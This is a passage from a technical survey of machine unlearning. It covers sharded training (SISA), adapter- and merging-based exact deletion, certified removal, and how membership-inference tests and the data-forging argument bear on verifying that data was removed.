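Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, measured how sharding and deletion affect fairness on three datasets: Adult (predicting income), Bank (predicting whether a customer will open a deposit) and COMPAS (predicting reoffending). One of their measures was disparate impact, the rate of favourable decisions for the disadvantaged group divided by the rate for the advantaged group, which is 1 when the rates are equal. Dividing the data into 5 to 20 shards had no consistent effect on fairness, and neither did deleting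 up to 20 percent of the data at random.

They then deleted half the records of one group, such as half the women or half the men. In nine of ten such cases, SISA with the likely requesters grouped together came closer to equal rates of favourable decisions than full retraining or an approximate method did. This is limited evidence against the worry. A model can give groups favourable decisions at equal rates and still make much worse predictions for one of them, and the network had only one hidden layer. The researchers also chose whom to delete by group alone, whereas the original concern was about people who ask for deletion because the model treats them badly.

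### The cost of running the system

Besides retraining models after deletions, a provider using SISA must run every constituent model for each prediction. Twenty constituents, each the size of the original model, therefore take 20 times as much computation per query as the original. *SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning methods, notes that adding shards also gives the provider more models to train and maintain, which limits how far the method scales.

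The provider also has to decide what to do with queries that arrive while it is retraining. *ERASER* (Hu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes the two obvious policies and an attack on each. If the provider retrains first, queries have to wait, and malicious users can stall the service by sending a new deletion request each time retraining finishes. If it answers queries first, it has to use the old model, and an attacker can keep probing that model for information about a person who has already asked for deletion. Article 17 of the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", which leaves some room for batching, although Hu and colleagues say European law requires immediate erasure and consider any such delay a breach.

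In Hu and colleagues' method, the provider retrains before answering only if the pending deletions could change the majority vote. Suppose that three of 20 constituents are waiting for retraining and that 12 of the other 17 agree on a label. At most eight votes can go against that label, whatever the three predict after retraining, so the provider can answer at once. Hu and colleagues report reductions of up to 99 percent in waiting time and 31 percent in computation. The deleted data still influences the stored weights until retraining takes place, so the method only limits what an outsider can learn in the meantime.

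Results outside image classification are mixed. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2023) tested SISA on neural networks that help run a database, for instance by estimating how many rows a query will return. Initial training took 10 to 30 percent longer than training a single model, but deletions were 7 to 22 times faster than full retraining, even though they removed 5 or 10 percent of the data.

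With random shards, a deletion of that size would have affected every constituent model. Kurmanji and colleagues avoided this by sorting the data on the column they used to choose which rows to delete, so most of the deleted rows fell in a few shards. They also used smaller networks for SISA, which adds to the speed-up. A provider that can't predict which data it will have to delete is unlikely to get similar results.

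Compared with ordinary retraining, sharding lowered accuracy by about 2 to 5 points for classifying records. For estimating row counts, the average relative error after deletion was about three times as high (48.4 against 16.9). Each constituent model was accurate on its own part of the table but did badly on wider ranges, and adding up the models' estimates also added up their errors.

### Why language models are harder

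A provider could in principle train a large language model with SISA by dividing the training text into shards and pretraining a separate model on each. Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The system would write a sentence one token at a time, averaging the models' predictions for each token.

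The extra computation SISA needs to generate text soon exceeds what it saves on retraining. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, and generating text takes about two per weight for each token. Suppose SISA replaces a single model with 20 constituents, each as large as that model. Retraining one constituent instead of all 20 saves 95 percent of the training computation, or 5.7 operations per weight for each training token. But running 19 additional models adds 38 operations per weight for each token generated, so the saving from one deletion is gone once the system has generated 0.15 tokens for every token of training text. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 1.5 trillion tokens of output, which a popular service can produce quickly.

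Smaller constituents would take less compute to run but would be less capable. Each constituent would also learn from only a twentieth of the text, and the same problem reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Retraining one shard takes a twentieth of the compute needed to retrain everything, but that is still a lot. If pretraining takes 60 days, each deletion takes three days on the same hardware.

Duplicates are also a bigger problem in web text, where a news story about someone may appear on hundreds of websites. Deleting every copy could require retraining every constituent model. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that even without exact copies, the remaining data may allow someone to infer the deleted item.

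Finally, a provider must decide to use SISA before training begins. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls sharding and checkpointing impractical for a model already in use, and even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights. Researchers have therefore mostly applied SISA to smaller additions on top of a shared pretrained model, called the base.

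### Fine-tuning in shards

The simplest approach is to pretrain one base model in the ordinary way and use SISA only for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and often private dataset. The provider can then remove any fine-tuning record exactly, but the pretraining data remains in the base model. Each constituent is also still a complete model. A model with 8 billion weights is about 16 gigabytes, so saving a checkpoint for each of 50 slices in 20 shards would require 16 terabytes.

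Adapters make this much smaller. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the provider trains while leaving the base model unchanged. In the most common kind, LoRA, the provider replaces a weight matrix W with W + XᵀY, where X and Y each have a small number of rows, r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the adapter has about 131,000 weights, or 0.8 percent of the matrix's 16.8 million.

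Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, use adapters to avoid retraining at the moment of deletion. Their method, S3T, trains one model per shard, as SISA does, but gives each slice its own adapter layers:

1. Train the adapter in the model's last layer on slice 1, with all the other adapters switched off.
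2. Freeze that adapter, and train the one in the second-last layer on slices 1 and 2.
3. Continue towards the first layer, adding one slice at each stage.

If someone asks to delete a record in slice 3, the provider switches off the third adapter and all later ones. The first two never depended on slice 3, so they can stay. This immediately returns the model to its state after stage 2, and the provider doesn't need a separate checkpoint for each stage.

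A deletion from slice 1 would disable every adapter, so S3T trains several copies of each model with the slices in different orders. With three slices, the orders might be 1-2-3, 3-1-2 and 2-3-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the first copy loses all its fine-tuning and the second keeps only the part from slice 3, but the third keeps everything learned from slices 2 and 3, so the provider switches to it. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the best deletion performance never requires more orders than there are slices. They tested the method on models with 86 million to 13 billion weights.

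S3T shifts computation from deletion to initial training, which suits a provider that can't tolerate interruptions. Whether it counts as exact depends on the definition. After a deletion, the deleted record no longer influences any active weight, but the system has fewer adapters than if it had been trained without that record, so the two procedures don't give the same distribution of models. To meet the Toronto definition, the provider would still have to retrain the disabled adapters. Under either definition, the method can remove only fine-tuning data, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody asks to delete pretraining data.

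### Merging models

Running many constituents is expensive even when they are small. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, avoid this by combining them into one set of weights. They start from a pretrained model with weights M₀ and fine-tune it separately on each task, where a task might be the posts of one user. The difference between the fine-tuned weights and M₀ is that user's task vector, τ. The merged model is:

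M = M₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T

To remove user 2, the provider subtracts τ₂. Apart from small rounding errors, this produces the same model as merging only the other users' models from the start. It works because addition keeps each user's contribution separate, which ordinary training doesn't. Cao and Yang's spam filter relied on the same property.

The provider doesn't have to store all the task vectors. It can recompute τ₂ when user 2 asks for deletion, as long as it repeats the fine-tuning exactly, with the same random seed, software and hardware. To do this, it must keep each user's data until that user asks for its removal.

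Kuo and colleagues illustrate the saving with 500 Twitter users who all ask for their data to be deleted. Merging required about 250 times less computation than ordinary fine-tuning, which is roughly the expected ratio. Retraining one model after each deletion means training on 499 users' data, then 498, and so on, for a total of 124,750 passes over a single user's data. With merging, the provider trains once on each user's data, for a total of 500.

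Merging loses accuracy because hundreds of task vectors interfere with one another. Earlier remedies kept a mask for each user that selected the weights most relevant to that user's task. But those masks depended on the merged model, and therefore on everybody's data, so one deletion required rebuilding all of them. Kuo and colleagues solve this by choosing a random sign, plus or minus, for every weight before training. Each user's fine-tuning may move a weight only in the chosen direction, and the mask records which weights moved. Each mask depends only on that user's data, so the provider can discard it after a deletion.

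This improved accuracy by 5 to 80 percent over plain merging in tests with up to 2,500 merged models. But each mask needs one bit per weight, compared with 32 bits for the weight itself, so 2,500 masks take as much storage as 78 additional models. The provider also has to know which user or task a query belongs to in order to apply the right mask. The largest models in these experiments had 1.5 billion weights, which is small for a language model.

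A provider can use this method to remove all of a user's fine-tuning data exactly. To remove a single post, it can recompute the user's task vector with and without that post, then replace the first vector with the second. M₀ doesn't change in either case, so merging can't remove anything learned in pretraining.

### Experts that the provider can leave out

*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the idea to much larger pieces of a model. It uses a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. Normally the provider trains all the experts together, so all the data has some influence on every expert. In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains an expert separately on its own private data. The developers then combine these experts with one trained on public data and add the routing without any joint training.

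To withdraw a dataset from FlexOlmo, the provider leaves out the corresponding expert, without retraining anything. The largest models had 37 billion weights, with 20 billion active at a time. Across 31 tasks, combining the public expert with the private ones improved performance by an average of 41 percent in relative terms. FlexOlmo is therefore the strongest evidence that isolated training can work for a language model of useful size.

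However, an owner who wants to withdraw one document from a collection of millions has to retrain the whole expert or lose everything else it learned. Removing the expert also leaves the public data in the shared expert, including any copies of the private documents that were already online. Removable modules for hazardous knowledge have a similar problem, since the rest of the model may learn the same things from other sources.

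The provider can avoid the problem by keeping data out of the weights. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) describes a system that leaves an image model unchanged, stores new examples in an external cache, and consults the cache when it makes a prediction. Deleting an example from the cache removes its contribution immediately. The paper doesn't count this as unlearning, because the example never influenced the weights, but it may be enough for a provider that only has to honour deletion requests.

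None of these designs helps someone whose data is in an existing model's pretraining text. Removing that data exactly still requires retraining the base model, and *SoK* cites this kind of expense as the reason for turning to approximate unlearning.

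## Approximate unlearning and the ways of measuring it

A provider that did not set up SISA or a similar method before training can achieve exact unlearning only by retraining the whole model. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, which makes retraining a model of that size for each request impractical. Approximate unlearning avoids that cost by adjusting the trained model instead. Because that model learned from the forget set, the provider needs some evidence that the adjusted model is close to a retrained one. Researchers define "close" in at least three different ways.

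### Three meanings of "close"

Weight distance compares the weights w″ produced by unlearning with the weights w′ produced by retraining. It is ‖w″ − w′‖, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. It is awkward to use because the provider has to retrain the model to calculate it, and could then just use the retrained model. Retraining twice also gives different weights, even when done honestly, so some distance is normal.

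Statistical indistinguishability compares the whole distribution of models that unlearning can produce with the distribution that retraining can produce. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call a procedure (ε, δ)-certified removal if two inequalities hold for every set T of possible models:

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

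P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in T) + δ

In words, the probability that an unlearned model has any given property is at most e^ε times the probability that a retrained model has it, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound holds with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical, which is the Toronto definition. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, a property that 1 percent of retrained models have can appear in at most about 2.7 percent of unlearned ones. Finding that property is therefore weak evidence that the provider ever trained on the deleted data.

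The third meaning is similar behaviour, which concerns only the models' outputs. The easiest check is accuracy on the forget set, and the most common privacy check is membership inference, a statistical test of whether an example was in the training data. Both are much easier than comparing distributions, so most papers on unlearning deep networks rely on them.

### Subtracting logged updates

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, propose that the provider record which examples were in each minibatch and how much each minibatch changed the weights. When someone asks for deletion, the provider subtracts every update from a minibatch that contained the person's data:

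new weights = final weights − (sum of the updates from the affected minibatches)

Graves and colleagues call this amnesiac unlearning. It is the same shortcut that failed in the toy case with the examples 4 and 10. They acknowledge that the result differs from retraining but argue that the difference is small when few minibatches are involved.

The subtraction also removes too much. In a minibatch of 32, it undoes the contribution of 31 other examples along with the deleted one. When Graves and colleagues removed up to 1 percent of the minibatches, accuracy stayed close to its original level. Beyond that it dropped quickly, and they had to train briefly on the retained data to restore it. The log can also take up a lot of storage. Each update is as large as the model, so logging 10,000 updates takes as much space as 10,000 checkpoints, unless the provider records only the minibatches with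 data that people may ask to delete.

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, a paper from the Toronto group, work out what this kind of subtraction misses. They expand the whole series of training updates around the starting weights w(0), which gives approximately:

w(t) ≈ w(0) − η × (sum of all the minibatch gradients at w(0)) + (interaction terms)

The sum is easy to correct, because each gradient in it is calculated at the same starting weights and the order doesn't matter. The provider adds the deleted example's gradient back to the final weights, once for each epoch and scaled by the learning rate and minibatch size. Thudi and colleagues call this single-gradient unlearning. The interaction terms describe how each example changed the gradients of the later ones. Thudi and colleagues don't correct these terms, because computing all the ones that involve the deleted example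 would take about as much computation as training when the minibatch size is 1.

The toy case shows both parts of an example's effect. At the starting weight of 0, the example 4 gives a step of 2 and the example 10 a step of 5, for a total of 7. Training ends at 6 instead, because the first step moved the weight towards 10 and so shortened the second step by 1. Removing the 4 properly means undoing both the step of 2 and the shortening of 1, which gives 5, but single-gradient unlearning undoes only the step of 2 and gives 4.

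Thudi and colleagues then estimate the size of the interaction terms. They call this estimate the unlearning error, and it stands in for weight distance:

e = η² × (‖w(t) − w(0)‖ / t) × σ × (t² − t)/2

Here t is the number of training steps, and σ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move, averaged over training. The provider can calculate e without retraining, even before anyone requests a deletion. The value of e is larger when training lasts longer, moves the weights further, or passes through regions where the gradient changes sharply.

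Across 160 training set-ups on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the unlearning error correlated strongly with the actual weight distance, at 0.90 and 0.88. Thudi and colleagues reduced both by adding a penalty during training that discourages the model from giving very different scores to different labels, which keeps the weights closer to where they started. For a small language model that classified film reviews, this cut the weight distance from 4.35 to 0.57 with almost no change in accuracy. Image classifiers lost more accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy fell from 77.1 to 73.2 percent when the penalty reduced the unlearning error by about a quarter.

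A provider can use these results to choose between ways of training, but not to determine when unlearning is complete. The film-review model with a weight distance of 4.35 had an unlearning error of 85, so the two quantities are not on the same scale. (The derivation also appears to drop a factor of 1/η, which wouldn't affect comparisons at a single learning rate.) Thudi and colleagues concede that they have no scale for judging how small the error must be. In most of their experiments, the "retrained" model continued from a checkpoint already trained on the whole dataset, so the distances leave out any influence the deleted data had before that checkpoint.

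### Certified removal

Guo and colleagues prove their guarantee for linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. With a suitable loss function, such a model has a single best set of weights, and training finds it whatever the starting point. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, draw a random vector b and add the term b·w to the loss. Then train to the minimum, w*.
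2. When someone requests a deletion, calculate Δ, the gradient at w* of the deleted example's share of the loss, and H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the retained data.
3. Move the weights to w* + H⁻¹Δ. This is a Newton step, a standard way to jump towards the minimum of a function.
4. Add a bound on the remaining error to a running total. If the total exceeds a fixed budget, retrain from scratch with new noise.

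The Newton step works because the gradients of all the examples cancel at w*. Once one example is removed, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, and the step moves to the point where they would if the loss were quadratic. In the toy case without noise, training to the minimum on the examples 4 and 10 gives a weight of 7. The gradient of the 4 there is 3 and the second derivative is 1, so the step moves the weight to 10, exactly where training on the 10 alone would end.

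For losses that aren't quadratic, the step lands slightly off the new minimum, leaving a small gradient whose direction may reveal the deleted example. The random term b from step 1 hides it, because an outsider who doesn't know b can't tell whether the leftover gradient came from the deletion or from the noise. More noise hides more deletions but makes the model less accurate. If the noise has standard deviation σ, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the total leftover gradient can reach about 0.23σ before the provider has to retrain.

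Guo and colleagues tested this on a million photographs of scenes. By accepting a fall in accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 percent, they could make more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with 124 seconds to train the classifier. Unusual examples were harder to remove. Among handwritten digits, the oddly shaped ones needed the largest corrections, presumably because the model had learned them individually.

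The proof does not extend to deep networks, whose loss has many minima. The scene classifier used a deep network only to turn photographs into features, and the provider could delete data only from the linear layer on top. The guarantee therefore does not cover the data used to pretrain the network, and SISA's guarantee has the same gap when its constituents share a pretrained network. The provider can instead train the feature network with differential privacy, which limits each record's influence on it. On house numbers, at an ε of about 0.1, this approach gave 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 22.7 percent for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

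Researchers are still trying to make the approach practical for larger models. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) builds on certified removal, using local weight updates and a perturbed loss. Its stated aim is to approximate the retrained model's predictive performance well, which does not require the two models to be statistically indistinguishable. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) addresses the case where a provider no longer has the retained data, which the matrix H in the Newton step depends on.

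Like SISA's guarantee, certified removal does not cover requests that react to a published model.

### Fine-tuning and membership inference

The easiest methods to apply to deep networks fine-tune the model against the forget set. The provider reverses the sign of the training loss, so that fine-tuning raises the loss on the forget set. Used alone, this soon damages the model's performance on other data, so NegGrad+ also lowers the loss on the retained data. SCRUB, a more elaborate version, pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model while keeping its other predictions close to the original's. A simpler variant, from Graves and colleagues, gives the forget set random wrong labels and continues training.

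None of these methods has a natural stopping point. A retrained model would classify many of the deleted photographs correctly, because it has learned from similar ones. If retrained models get 85 percent of them right, an unlearned model that gets 20 percent right is also very different from a retrained one, and its unusual failures show which data the provider removed.

Membership inference is a test for subtler traces. Like the attack on SISA's shards, it relies on a model's extra confidence about its training examples. The attacker takes high confidence in the right answer as a sign that the example was in the training data. To find out how high is suspicious, the attacker can train "shadow models" on their own data, so that they know which examples each model has seen. With an unlearned model, the attacker tries to distinguish the unlearned examples from examples the model never saw.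 An accuracy of 50 percent is no better than guessing, so the closer the attacker's accuracy is to 50 percent, the better the unlearning appears.

Graves and colleagues report recall, the share of the deleted examples that the attacker correctly identifies as training data. On CIFAR-100, recall fell from 97 percent before amnesiac unlearning to zero immediately afterwards. Zero recall is not conclusive, because an attacker wrongly identifies some examples as training data even when the model never saw them, so a retrained model could score above zero. Merely continuing to train on the retained data also brought recall down, to 9 percent after one epoch and zero after three, although Graves and colleagues consider this method inadequate. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, they could still reconstruct a somewhat recognisable 3 from the model after ten epochs of continued training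 without any 3s. They acknowledge that such attacks do not measure how much information a model has retained.

### How the three meanings come apart

Two models can behave identically even when their weights are far apart. For example, a network with two hidden units, whose incoming weights are 2 and −1, computes max(0, 2x) + max(0, −x). Swapping the units changes the weights to −1 and 2, a distance of about 4.2, but does not change the output for any x. Large networks have an enormous number of such rearrangements.

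Weights that are nearly equal to a retrained model's can still reveal the deleted data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which every training example has a feature that no other example has. The weight for that feature is exactly 0 unless the example was in the training data. If unlearning reduces the weight to 0.001, the model is very close to a retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't 0 knows that the provider trained on the example.

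Thudi and colleagues prove that a small average weight distance limits the difference between the two distributions, provided that training adds smooth random noise to the final weights. The linear model has no such noise, so the proof does not apply to it. A shift of 0.001 does little to distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one if the weight varies by 0.1 between retrainings, but it is enough to tell them apart if the weight never varies. Weight distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much retrained models differ from one another.

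A model can also pass a membership test that averages over the forget set even if individual examples remain detectable. Suppose the forget set has two photographs, one clear and one blurred. Models that never saw either are about 90 percent confident of the right label for the clear photograph and 60 percent for the blurred one, and these values vary little between training runs. After unlearning, the model is 60 percent confident for the clear photograph and 90 percent for the blurred one, so the average is still about 75 percent although both individual values have changed.

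An attacker who pools the two photographs sees one value of 60 and one of 90, and the same accuracy, just as with a retrained model. But an attacker who knows what to expect for each photograph will notice that the model is far too confident about the blurred one, and less confident about the clear one than a model that had never seen it would be.

Experiments show a similar mismatch between measures. Thudi and colleagues compared weight distance with a membership risk score after amnesiac unlearning in 27 training set-ups. The correlations were −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, so models with weights closer to those of a retrained model were not reliably safer against membership inference.

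### Stronger tests

Most evaluations of unlearning used a pooled attack, which applies the same decision rule to every example. Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the best of these attacks with one that uses a separate rule for each example. They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and applied each unlearning method to 40 forget sets of 200 images per classifier, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these models to prepare the attack and the other half as targets.

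For each image, the per-example attack uses 128 models that learned and then unlearned it and 128 that never trained on it. It fits a bell curve to each group's confidence values and checks which curve better explains the target model's confidence. It would identify both of the photographs above at once.

Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78 percent of the time. After either of the two best unlearning methods, including SCRUB, the pooled attack's accuracy fell below 55 percent, which makes the unlearning look nearly successful. The per-example attack was significantly stronger, even though the pooled attack could learn its rule from the target model's own outputs. Its results showed that the usual tests had overestimated the privacy that unlearning provides, for both language models and image classifiers.

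The attacker in this experiment knows the training procedure and has data like the provider's. Few outsiders would have both. Hayes and colleagues accept that such an attack may be unrealistic, but defend it because papers on unlearning rarely specify an attacker, and because the failure of a weak attack is little evidence of how close a model is to a retrained one. Their argument is persuasive if the provider claims that unlearning approximates retraining. A provider that claims only to resist casual snooping could reasonably use a weaker test.

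Hayes and colleagues also found that unlearning helped some people while harming others. Several methods made some deleted examples harder to detect and others easier. With two leading methods, over half of the examples that nobody had asked to delete became more exposed. Part of the difficulty is that models unlearn different examples at different rates, so no single stopping point suits them all. The researchers tried a simple way of adapting the stopping point to each example, but it didn't help.

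The first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, used a per-example test from the start. It ran in 2023 and attracted 1,121 teams. They had to remove some people's photographs from a model that estimates age from faces, in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe how the organisers scored the entries. For each deleted photograph, they tried many simple rules for telling unlearned models from retrained ones and kept the most successful. From its error rates they estimated ε:

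estimated ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)

FPR and FNR are the rates at which the rule mistakes one kind of model for the other. When δ is negligible, the estimate of ε is 0 if both rates are 50 percent and ln 9, or about 2.2, if both are 10 percent. The organisers gave each photograph fewer points for a higher ε, averaged the points, and reduced the score if the model had become less accurate.

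A successful attack shows that ε is at least a certain size, apart from sampling error. If an attack fails because the models behave similarly, that doesn't establish statistical indistinguishability, since a better attack might succeed. The proof for linear classifiers covers every possible attack.

Several of the top entries did better by this measure than established methods, including SCRUB, though their designers had tuned them to this score and the older methods had other goals. The entry with the best forgetting score also lost the most accuracy, because it removed 99 percent of the network's weights. Triantafillou and colleagues also compared the score with the most common measure in the literature, the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. They conclude that the gap is a poor substitute for the score, because methods with similar gaps often had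 very different scores.

Careful testing, however, takes a lot of computation. The competition used 512 retrained models to judge each entry, while a provider usually chooses approximate unlearning to avoid retraining even once. An outside auditor would need just as much computation. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that a provider could test a method thoroughly once and then rely on it for later deletions, if it performs predictably on new data. When they tried the methods on a dataset of handwritten characters with only light tuning, some of the top entries still beat the established methods, but others did not.

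## The forging argument, premise by premise

Researchers judge approximate unlearning by how closely the resulting model resembles one retrained without the forget set. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that this resemblance can't show whether the provider unlearned anything, because training with or without the forget set can produce the same weights. They argue that a training log can't show it either. They presented the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022. One of them, Nicolas Papernot, had also helped design SISA, so the argument applies to the Toronto group's own method as well as to its rivals.

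### Two people with the same example

Suppose Ana and Ben contribute identical photographs with the same label, and Ana later withdraws hers. The provider may not have to change the model, since the model could have learned from Ben's photograph whatever it learned from Ana's.

Thudi and colleagues compare the model to a castle built from borrowed Lego blocks. If two friends lent identical blocks and the castle uses only one, the builder can return the spare without changing the castle. They also imagine a builder who paints other blocks to look like the one a friend wants back. The painting stands for forging, which means finding other data that produces the same training updates within a tolerance.

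Take the case of a model with one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards an example at each training step. Ana's and Ben's examples are both 4, and Carla's is 10. The provider picks two of the three examples at random and trains on each once. If it picks Ana's and then Carla's, the weight moves to 2 and then to 6. Ben's followed by Carla's would have produced the same values. When Ana withdraws, the provider could replace her name with Ben's in its records, and nobody could find anything wrong with the weights.

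But leaving the model alone isn't always right, even here. If the provider picked both 4s, the final weight is 3, whereas retraining on the examples from Ben and Carla would give 6 or 4.5, depending on the order. Two times in three, doing nothing leaves a model that retraining could have produced. It still fails the Toronto definition, which requires the whole distribution of models to match.

### The steps of the argument

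Identical examples are a special case. The argument needs only that different data can have nearly the same effect on training, and it runs as follows:

1. Whether a provider has unlearned data depends on the weights the model ends with, or on the series of weights in its training log.
2. Each update averages over a minibatch, so different minibatches can give nearly the same update.
3. A verifier who repeats a training step has to tolerate a small error, because hardware doesn't reproduce calculations exactly.
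4. One series of weights can therefore have two acceptable logs, one with the forget set and one without it.
5. So neither the weights nor the log settles whether the provider unlearned the data.

Thudi and colleagues don't believe the first premise. They attribute it to earlier research on approximate unlearning, and they use the other premises to argue that it leads to an absurd result: a model that is "both unlearnt and not unlearnt at the same time". Whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on the claims about minibatches and hardware.

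### What a verifier can check in a training log

The idea of checking a training log comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed it as a way for the owner of a stolen model to prove that they had trained it. During training, the owner logs checkpoints, the examples in each minibatch, the training settings and signatures of the data. The signatures prevent the owner from inventing a suitable dataset afterwards. A thief who has only the final weights has no such log, and Jia and colleagues argue that making one up would take at least as much computation as training did.

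To check the log, a verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the updates that follow it, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verification error is the distance between the result and that checkpoint. Repeating every update would take as much computation as training, so Jia and colleagues suggest checking only the largest updates in each epoch.

The verification error is rarely zero, even for an honest log, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 4 and 4 to 10,000. If it adds them one at a time, the total stays at 10,000, because 10,004 rounds down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 10,008, which rounds up to 10,010. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) explains that machine-learning software often tries several versions of a calculation and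 keeps the fastest. The order of addition can therefore change between runs, which slightly changes the result.

These errors start small and grow. Jia and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, then repeated the training from the same starting weights with the same minibatches. They expressed the error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. It was about 0.001 for single steps but 0.955 for the whole run, so the repeated run ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. Restricting the software to reproducible operations lowered the whole-run error to 0.569 but reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. The restriction didn't help on a larger network.

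A verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training, each starting from a logged checkpoint, and accept errors up to some threshold. Errors in a forged log don't carry over from one check to the next, because each check starts from the logged weights.

Thudi and colleagues reject proof-of-unlearning, the idea that a provider could prove unlearning in the same way, by handing over a log of retraining in which the forget set never appears. Proof-of-learning is meant to stop a thief who has only the final weights. A provider that wants to avoid retraining is in a much better position, because it already has the complete log of the original training, and only the steps that used the forget set are a problem for it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) notes that the method's designers were unable to give a formal security analysis of the checking procedure,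 so its security was not fully established even against thieves.

### Valid logs and forgeable datasets

Thudi and colleagues turn this picture into definitions. Write w(t) for the checkpoint after t steps, x(t) for the minibatch used next, and g(w, x) for the weights that one update on minibatch x produces from weights w. The log is valid with tolerance ε if, at every step,

distance between w(t+1) and g(w(t), x(t)) ≤ ε

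A log is valid if a verifier who repeats every step comes within ε of the next checkpoint each time. The definition doesn't limit the order of the minibatches or how often each one appears. A log that uses the same minibatch a hundred times in a row can therefore be valid, although ordinary training would never produce it.

Given two datasets, D and D′, a forging map takes any log of training on D that a verifier could reproduce exactly and returns a log with the same weights, in which every minibatch comes from D′. The new log must be valid with tolerance ε. If such a map exists, D′ forges D. If there is also a map in the other direction, the two datasets are forgeable. For unlearning, D is the original training data and D′ is the retained data.

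In the one-weight model, if the first minibatch contains a 4 and a 10, the average is 7 and the weight moves from 0 to 3.5. A minibatch with a 6 and an 8 has the same average, so it gives the same update whatever the weight was before. A log showing the 6 and the 8 would be valid with zero tolerance, even if the provider had trained on the 4 and the 10.

Thudi and colleagues prove that, at zero tolerance, two datasets are forgeable exactly when training on either can produce the same series of weights. The same models are then possible with both datasets, but the proof does not show that they are equally likely. Some could be common results of training on D but extremely rare results of training on D′.

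A forging map also has to work for every log that training on D could produce. Proving that two datasets are forgeable is therefore harder than showing that one particular log has an alternative, which is all a provider needs to account for one model.

### Why different data can give the same update

The second premise is based on an observation by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021). They point out that an update adds up the contributions of many examples, so it is hard to recover the examples from the update, and other examples may give nearly the same total.

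How closely a substitute minibatch can match the original gradient depends on the model. In the one-weight model, the substitute has to match a single number. A neural network's gradient has one component for every weight, so even in a small network the substitute has to match tens of thousands of numbers at once. An exact match between unrelated minibatches is very unlikely in that case, so the argument depends on approximate matches.

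Large minibatches make approximate matches easier because each example contributes less to the average gradient. If two minibatches of 1,000 examples differ in only one example, their average gradients differ by a thousandth of the difference between those two examples' gradients. With minibatches of 32, the difference would be about 31 times as large.

Thudi and colleagues also describe two conditions under which one dataset can forge another with minibatches of any size. One is that the datasets contain similar examples. If changing an example by a distance r changes the update by at most L × r, then any example within ε/L of the original can replace it. With L = 10 and ε = 0.001, the substitute would have to be within 0.0001 of the original, so it would be practically a copy. This condition may hold for a news story that appears on many websites, but not for a family photograph that exists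 only once.

The other condition is that D′ is so varied that, for every possible example and every set of weights, it contains something that gives nearly the same update. Such a dataset could forge a class of others, though Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that building one might be difficult. We can learn little from either condition about an ordinary dataset with a few records removed, so the more important result is a theorem about random data.

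### The theorem

The theorem assumes that D and D′ both consist of minibatches of b examples, and that every example is an independent random draw from the same source. The proof shows that the updates from D and D′ are both likely to be close to the same average:

1. At given weights, the update from one random example has an average value μ and a total variance σ², which is the sum of the variances of all its components. Averaging over b examples reduces the total variance to σ²/b.
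2. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its average, the update from a minibatch is ε or more away from μ with probability at most σ²/(bε²).
3. The update in the original log is therefore within ε of μ with probability at least 1 − σ²/(bε²). If D′ has n minibatches, at least one of them gives an update within ε of μ with probability at least 1 − (σ²/(bε²))^n.
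4. When both updates are within ε of μ, they are within 2ε of each other, so one can replace the other in a log with tolerance 2ε.

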